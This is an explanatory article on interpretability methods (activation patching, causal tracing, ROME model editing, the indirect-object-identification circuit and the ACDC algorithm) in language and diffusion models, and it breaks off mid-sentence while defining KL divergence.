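# Automated circuit discovery and causal tracing in language and diffusion models

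## What does it mean to locate a behaviour inside a generative model?

Causal tracing and automated circuit discovery are methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. In both, a researcher alters part of the network's internal state while it runs and measures how the output changes. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms that a person can understand. Researchers developed them on language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They later applied them to diffusion models, which generate images, and recently some text, by removing noise over many steps.

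Locating a behaviour inside a generative model means naming a small set of its parts and claiming that changing them changes the behaviour, while changing the rest mostly leaves it alone. For example, a researcher might look for the parts that make a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". No design document lists these parts, because training determines the model's millions or billions of numerical weights and nobody assigns a job to any of them. How good the researcher's claim is depends heavily on what they changed the parts to and how they scored the result.

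### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP block is a small network of units called neurons that processes each position separately.

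All of these components share one channel, the residual stream, which is a running vector at each position. The embedding starts it off. Every head and every MLP block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the input to a component $c$ is

$$r_c = e + \sum_{b \text{ before } c} o_b ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $o_b$ is whatever component $b$ wrote. (Most models also rescale the vector before each read.) Because the stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still one of the terms when a head in layer 20 reads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, follow earlier work in treating the whole model as a graph on this basis: the nodes are components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that its output can feed. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in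 its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

The graph is large even when its nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 such nodes, and with 1,188 nodes there are about 700,000 possible edges. When the nodes are single MLP neurons, the models have between 229,376 and 350,208.

A circuit is a small subgraph of components and edges claimed to be responsible for a behaviour. Definitions vary in strength. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the circuit as the mechanism the model actually uses, with the rest of the network largely irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a weaker definition, in which researchers typically test whether a collection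 of components is sufficient for the behaviour and don't claim to have found the smallest one. The weaker definition is the safer one to assume when reading the literature.

### Images out of noise

A text-to-image diffusion model learns from captioned pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

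where $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, until nothing but noise remains. The network sees the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network again and again. Each pass is a denoising step, which removes part of the noise.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, describe the parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied text-to-image model. A text encoder, which is a transformer with 12 blocks, turns the caption into vectors. A U-Net denoises a latent image, a compressed array that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. The U-Net shrinks the latent image through a series of "down" blocks, processes it in the middle and enlarges it through "up" blocks. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in the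 U-Net. These include self-attention layers, in which regions of the image exchange information, and cross-attention layers, in which image regions draw on the words of the caption. The rest are residual layers, which process the image without attention.

Many newer models use a diffusion transformer instead of a U-Net. The transformer cuts the latent image into patches and processes them as tokens through a stack of transformer blocks, so its components can again be described as writing to a residual stream. Some diffusion transformers keep cross-attention. Others use joint attention, which puts caption tokens and image patches into one sequence where each can attend to all the others, so information can flow in both directions between text and image.

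One more piece of machinery complicates any intervention. At every step, most text-to-image models make two noise predictions, one with the caption $c$ and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, c, t) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\big].$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent image and $w$ sets the guidance strength. With $w = 0$, the model uses only the prediction it makes with the caption. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes images follow their captions more closely.

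A component in a diffusion model has a separate activation at each denoising step, so a 70-layer U-Net that runs for 50 steps has 3,500 places to intervene, before counting guidance, which doubles the number of passes. The output is also an image, with no single right answer to score, so researchers often use an automatic measure such as CLIP-Score, which rates how well an image matches a caption.

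### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching is the basic experiment in both language and diffusion models. It compares a clean run, on an input that elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted run, on a minimally changed input that does not. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version with three passes. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the researcher saves its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", where the answer should be "Rome". Finally, it processes the Colosseum prompt again while the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information relevant to the difference between the two prompts. Repeating the last pass for every component gives a map of the model.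 Researchers often call such a sweep across layers and positions causal tracing.

The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Zhang and Nanda normalise it, so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean run:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

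In an invented example, the clean run has a logit difference of 4, so "Paris" is about 55 times as probable as "Rome". The corrupted run has a difference of −1, so "Rome" is more probable. Patching one head into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2, which recovers (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5, or 60%, of the gap.

The 60% figure is measured in logits. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only two possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 98% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run, so the same patch would recover 86% of the gap in probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

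A patch can also go the other way. A restoring patch copies clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for what brings the behaviour back. A corrupting patch copies corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for what breaks it. (Papers usually call these "denoising" and "noising", which is unfortunate now that people apply them to models that denoise for a living.) Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write down the indirect effect for each direction, meaning the part of the input's effect on the output that passes through a chosen component. With $Y(x, c(x'))$ for the logit difference on prompt $x$ when component $c$ takes the value it has on prompt $x'$, the two are

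$$\text{IE}_{\text{restoring}} = Y(x_{\text{cor}}, c(x_{\text{cl}})) - Y(x_{\text{cor}}, c(x_{\text{cor}})),$$

$$\text{IE}_{\text{corrupting}} = Y(x_{\text{cl}}, c(x_{\text{cl}})) - Y(x_{\text{cl}}, c(x_{\text{cor}})).$$

The restoring version tests sufficiency, which is whether restoring this component alone brings the behaviour back when everything else starts from its corrupted state. The corrupting version tests necessity, which is whether the behaviour persists without the component's clean value.

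Restoring and corrupting patches can give different estimates of the same component's importance. Suppose we apply a corrupting patch to the head that recovered 60%, and the logit difference falls only from 4 to 3. The indirect effect is 3 when restoring and 1 when corrupting, so the same head accounts for 60% or 20% of the gap, depending on the direction. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still works. If the answer needs both (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. The hypothetical head looks like one of the two components in an OR gate. Real models contain many OR gates, including some with backup components that become active only after a researcher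 disables the main one, an effect known as self-repair.

Their toy example of an AND gate also shows how depth affects patching results. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", then a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting patches show that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings all matter. A restoring patch on the neuron alone recovers the whole behaviour, because the neuron's clean value already includes the results of everything upstream. Restoring any of the other parts alone does not. A peak in a map of restoring patches can therefore mark where information has been combined without showing which parts brought it together.

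### What the comparison holds fixed

Activation patching only tests for the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with variations on "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process which landmark it is. Using an Italian version of the sentence finds components that track the language, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" finds those that select which fact to retrieve. Patching misses any component that the change doesn't affect, however important that component is. Comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden will not find the components that represent that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts.

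The corrupted prompt is therefore a large part of the hypothesis. Seth and colleagues say that well-formed pairs of clean and corrupted prompts are hard to construct, which has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. One shortcut is to add random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Basu and colleagues do this in a diffusion model. To find where the model handles style, for example, they add noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and then restore one layer at a time at every denoising step. Each run in such a comparison should start from the same random latent image, or the pictures will differ for reasons unrelated to the patch.

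Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another input; when that input is the corrupted prompt, this is the same as a corrupting patch. Resample ablation also tends to leave the network in a more ordinary state than the other two do. Zeroing a head can damage a model by feeding later layers a signal unlike anything from training, and the damage is then weak evidence of what the head does. Researchers also use ablation to check a finished circuit. They ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, a quantity called faithfulness.

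### Why reading the activations is not enough

Some ways of looking inside a network take less work than intervening on it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. An attention map shows how strongly a head weights each token. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's residual stream into token scores, as if the model had stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on teaching these techniques to non-experts, distinguishes methods like the logit lens, which read internal state, from patching, which intervenes on it.

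A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that anything later in the network uses it. Suppose a probe recovers a landmark's country from layer 3 with 95% accuracy, but no later component responds to the part of the vector that encodes the country. Replacing that part would not change the model's answer, despite the probe's accuracy. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that it is hard to separate what the model learned from what the probe learned during its own training. Attention maps have a limitation similar to the first, since a head may put most of its weight on "Eiffel" but copy across something that later components ignore or cancel out.

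Patching is a controlled experiment that tests whether an activation causally affects the output, with much better control than most experiments have. The patched run uses the same prompt and weights as the corrupted run, and the researcher changes only one activation, so any difference in the output must result from that change.

Restoring a component can leave the output unchanged even when that component carries relevant information. For example, if two components act as the inputs to an AND gate, restoring only one has no effect. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence than a changed one, which is firm evidence about the component for the prompts and score used.

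### From aspirin to attention heads

The formulas come from medicine. Epidemiologists have long wanted to know how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable and how much does not. For example, if giving up smoking prevents heart attacks, they might ask how much of the benefit does not come from lower blood pressure. Robins and Greenland formalised that question in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records that Judea Pearl adopted the definition in 2001 and called it the "natural" direct effect.

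Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, posted online in 2013) added a workable definition of the indirect effect, which had been the harder half. You can isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variable still, but no variable exists that you could hold still to switch off the direct path. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which in turn affects their recovery. To isolate the aspirin route, withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. In symbols,

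$$NIE = E[Y_{x^*, Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}],$$

where $x^*$ is no drug, $x$ is the drug and $Z_x$ is the aspirin intake that the drug would have caused. Put a prompt in place of the drug and an attention head in place of the aspirin, and this is activation patching. Which direction it is depends on which prompt counts as "no drug". If the corrupted prompt does, Pearl's effect is a restoring patch; if the clean prompt does, it is a corrupting patch. That is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who use "natural indirect effect" for the corrupting direction, need a footnote to say that Pearl's term matches their other quantity.

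Pearl also considers a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the drug cures the patient because, as with the AND gate, both inputs are present. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but they need not in nonlinear ones such as neural networks.

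In medicine, the natural indirect effect usually can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both on and off the drug under otherwise identical conditions. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions that would let a statistician estimate it anyway. Vig and colleagues saw that neural networks avoid this problem, because researchers can rerun the same sentence through the same weights under any intervention.

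They applied the idea to gender bias, mainly in the GPT-2 family of language models. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To find which neurons contributed to the difference, they kept the nurse sentence, set chosen neurons to their values from the man sentence, and measured how much the ratio changed. This amounts to a corrupting patch, since the nurse sentence elicits the stereotype. For attention heads, they used longer sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and replaced "she" with "he".

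The effect through the attention heads was concentrated in a few of them. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, patching 10 matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first 6 that the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. A copy of the model with random weights did not show this pattern, so the concentration came from training. It also appeared in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict the next token, but results were mixed in models such as BERT, which fill in blanks.

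Vig and colleagues presented the sparsity result at NeurIPS in 2020 as *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, and the longer article also examined how components combine. For heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together gave 112.3. Some of that gap may come from the measure, since ratios multiply where logit differences add, and the logarithm of a 113-fold change is only 4.7. However, Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures of bias. Either way, ranking neurons by their separate effects would have given little indication of their joint effect.

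## What does causal tracing show about where a language model keeps facts?

Causal tracing got its name from a study of factual recall, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In it, Meng, Bau and colleagues examined which internal states a model depends on when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They found an important group of states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where MLP blocks seem to contribute most to the answer. Later studies found important states in roughly the same place in many other models. It is less clear that the fact is stored there, because rewriting the fact works almost anywhere in the model, so a successful rewrite at that location is weak evidence of storage.

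### One fact, hundreds of runs

The method uses restoring patches, with random noise to create the corrupted run. For the Space Needle prompt, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save its hidden state, meaning the contents of the residual stream, at every token and layer.
2. Run it again, but add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, which is enough to hide which landmark the sentence is about.
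3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved state put back at one token and layer. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the probability of "Seattle".

The increase over the plain noisy run is that state's indirect effect, measured here in probability.

Step 3 has to be repeated for every combination of token and layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt needs 480 restored runs for each draw of noise.

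Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the noisy ones, a gap of about 18.6 percentage points. Some of the strongest effects came from the top layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was a strong effect at an earlier site, the last token of the subject, where restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the gap.

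A plausible reason for that position is that each token in GPT-2 can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token of "Space Needle" is the first place where the whole name is available. But the average over 1,000 facts hides cases in which part of the name was enough. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it seems to have been mainly "Madame".

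The peak at layer 15 doesn't show which components produced the useful part of the state, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

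Meng and colleagues then restored hidden states at a subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values didn't cause this change. This result is better evidence than the 6.6 points because it doesn't depend on restoring ten layers at once. It suggests that restoring a low-layer state helps only if MLP blocks in later layers can process it, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take the subject's name as input and add stored properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in the upper layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

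### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng and colleagues claimed that facts are stored in a model's weights, but causal tracing only changes activations during a single run. To test the claim, they built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one weight matrix in one MLP block.

An MLP block first computes a vector of neuron activations, then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get its output. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table in which the activations are the key $k$ and the output is the value $v$, so that $Wk \approx v$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first finds the landmark's key, $k_*$, by averaging the activations at the last subject token over a set of short random texts that end in the name. Next, it searches for an output vector, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is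 a". It then changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Among all the matrices that satisfy this condition, the formula picks the one that least disturbs the stored pairs, measured by total squared error.

Meng and colleagues tested the edits on CounterFact, a dataset they compiled of false statements to edit into a model. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also scored 100% on the edited prompt, but only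 40.4% on those similar subjects. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, and described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and edits around layer 18, close to where the traces peaked, carried over best to reworded prompts. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

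### How the experiment shapes the map

Meng and colleagues had checked that their maps held up under other kinds of noise. Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, for example replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16 at the last subject token, but this peak almost disappeared with replaced subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

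Adding noise doesn't always give the stronger peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as strong as adding noise did. Zhang and Nanda mainly worry that noise puts the network into states it never encounters in normal use. They found some evidence of this in a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the name into the answer, and on clean prompts they put 58% of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered only 49% of the logit difference, but the same patch recovered all of it when the corrupted prompt used a swapped name instead of noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism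 as well as removing the information.

The choice of score affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the name:

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
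| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last subject token. The last subject token's prominence is therefore partly due to measuring probability, as the original study did.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerates the peak. When noise was used to corrupt the input and probability to measure the effect, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. Restoring single MLP layers gave only a weak peak. A window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between layers, or its layers may have a joint effect that they lack individually. In either case, a result from a ten-layer window applies to those layers as a group, which make up about a fifth of GPT-2 XL.

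Besides using the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise where possible, and trying single layers before windows of several layers. They don't claim that the results from noise are an illusion, and their comparison doesn't cover the experiment with frozen MLP outputs. I would trust the narrow peak in the middle layers less than any other part of the original map.

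### Editing a fact where it isn't

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers where that fact's trace is strongest. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, using a window of five MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers ranging from the first to the last.

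For each layer, they measured tracing as the share of the lost probability that a patch recovered. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and 0.1% once noise hides the subject, so a patch that brought it back to 46% would score about 0.5. They measured editing with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

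$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{false})}.$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with stronger traces there. At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

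ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL or a second dataset. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across those conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles tracing and has little practical use.

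These results rule out using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit, at least for these models and methods. They also weaken the argument from ROME, because a successful edit at one layer can't show that the fact is stored there if edits also succeed at nearly every other layer. The results don't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where a model's activations carry factual information, and they accept that it helped establish the role of MLP blocks at the last subject token. ROME works better at that token than at others, though they note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

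Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every block adds to the same stream, a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any middle MLP layer could hold any given fact. Their conjecture would explain why edits succeed throughout the middle of the network, but not why they also succeed at layer 1. A simpler explanation is that ROME searches for any block output $v_*$ that will produce the new answer, whether or not the block had anything to do with the old one.

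*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* adapts techniques for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. In one example, the edits seem to be strong evidence for a location that is clearly wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, raise the same issue for methods that try to remove knowledge by updating only selected parts of a model. They argue that nobody had evaluated these methods thoroughly enough to know whether restricting the updates helps.

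### The same two sites in newer models

Later work supports the broad pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the noise procedure to four models, including masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP blocks, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Disabling MLP blocks pointed to the same early layers. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, which may mean that they spread recall over more of the network.

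The role of attention in the early layers is less settled. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the effects are concentrated in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but in early attention layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The 2026 paper also found an early attention effect in Qwen, but it was secondary to the effect in the MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that early attention mattered somewhat more in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

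*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* also reports traces of 100 sentences with single-token subjects. In every model, the token right after the subject became more important. The paper suggests that a model normally builds up information over the tokens of a name, and that a one-token name is too short for this, so some of the recall moves to the next token.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients, and finds the two sites in all the language models it covers. Two models that accept images, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show the same sites when an image replaces the subject's name. Three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, do not use the early MLP blocks in the same way, even though their underlying language models do. Evidently, a model that has a mechanism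 for recalling facts may not use it when the subject is given in an unfamiliar form.

Causal tracing is better at showing which tokens matter than what the model uses them for. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several right answers, such as a request for cities in a given country, and finds that both the subject and the answers already given matter. The earlier answers could be helping the model recall more cities or stopping it from repeating itself, and the trace looks the same in both cases. To distinguish between them, the paper separates what attention takes from each token and blocks attention to chosen tokens.

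### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) applies patching to hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes correctly said Naypyidaw and sometimes said Yangon. Using correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt avoids the usual difficulty of constructing a corrupted prompt.

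Akarlar then swapped hidden states between correct and hallucinated runs, one layer at a time, just after the first generated token. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Putting a hallucinated state into a correct run led to a hallucination in 68.5% of trials on average across layers, with a peak of 87.5% at layer 20. The reverse patch produced a correct answer in 16.0% of trials on average, with a peak of 33.3% at layer 24. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is like a basin, which the model enters more easily than it leaves.

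The data don't yet support that. Resampling the prompts without a patch gave correct answers 10.4% of the time, which is a useful baseline for corrections but not for corruptions. About 55% of ordinary completions for the 27 prompts were hallucinations, according to the study's counts, so an average corruption rate of 68.5% may not be far above chance, though the eight patched prompts could differ from the rest. A better control would continue each correct run from the same point without a patch and count how often it goes wrong.

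The paper also gives four different correction rates for the same layer and step: 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%, or between 3 and 8 successes out of 24. Its significance test uses the highest. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and calls the best-layer results exploratory. Even a reliable gap would have a more ordinary explanation than a basin, since an AND gate produces the same asymmetry.

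## How does an algorithm find a circuit?

Most circuit-finding algorithms start with the whole network and remove edges until only those needed for a behaviour remain. ACDC, from 2023, tests edges one at a time. Later methods train an adjustable strength for each edge, or train a separate model to do the pruning. All of these methods automate a search that researchers first did by hand. Their developers all tested them on the same sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small.

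### The circuit that picks the right name

The task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Zhang and Nanda also used in their tests of noise. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names across 100,000 such prompts, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

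A simple rule solves the task: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and answer with the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule, in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
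| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to produce the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
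| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when a researcher disables the regular name movers |

The evidence for these roles goes beyond attention patterns. To check whether name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

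They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that reversed one or both signals. Reversing the name signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal cut it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit, and reversing both cut it to −3.16. Evidently, the heads mainly pass on the position.

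### Patching one path

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching changes only what one chosen component, the receiver, gets from the head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
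2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head set to its value from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, and let the MLP blocks compute as usual.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads stay fixed in step 2, so the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues first took the final output as the receiver and found the name movers. They then took the name movers as receivers, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back to the earlier groups.

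A receiver can also be just the queries, keys or values of a head. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so they change which tokens the name movers attend to, but not the values at those tokens.

To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But they left all the MLP blocks in place, and the model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route the names, but not the whole computation.

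The circuit suggested a way to fool the model. If repetition marks a name for exclusion, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

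### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a score that measures it. They then decide which components to treat as nodes of the graph. Finally, they patch repeatedly until they have removed everything that isn't needed for the behaviour. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates only this last step. A person still has to make the earlier choices and explain what the resulting circuit does.

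For GPT-2 small, the nodes are MLP blocks and attention heads, with separate inputs for each head's query, key and value, which gives about 32,000 edges. The algorithm is short:

1. Save every component's activation on the corrupted prompt, and start with the complete graph.
2. Begin at the output. Take one incoming edge, replace what passes along it with the corrupted value, and run the clean prompt.
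3. If the output gets worse by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good, so that it carries the corrupted value from then on. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move back through the network until the input.

"Worse" here means further from the full model's predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution $P$ and another distribution $Q$ over possible next tokens $y$,

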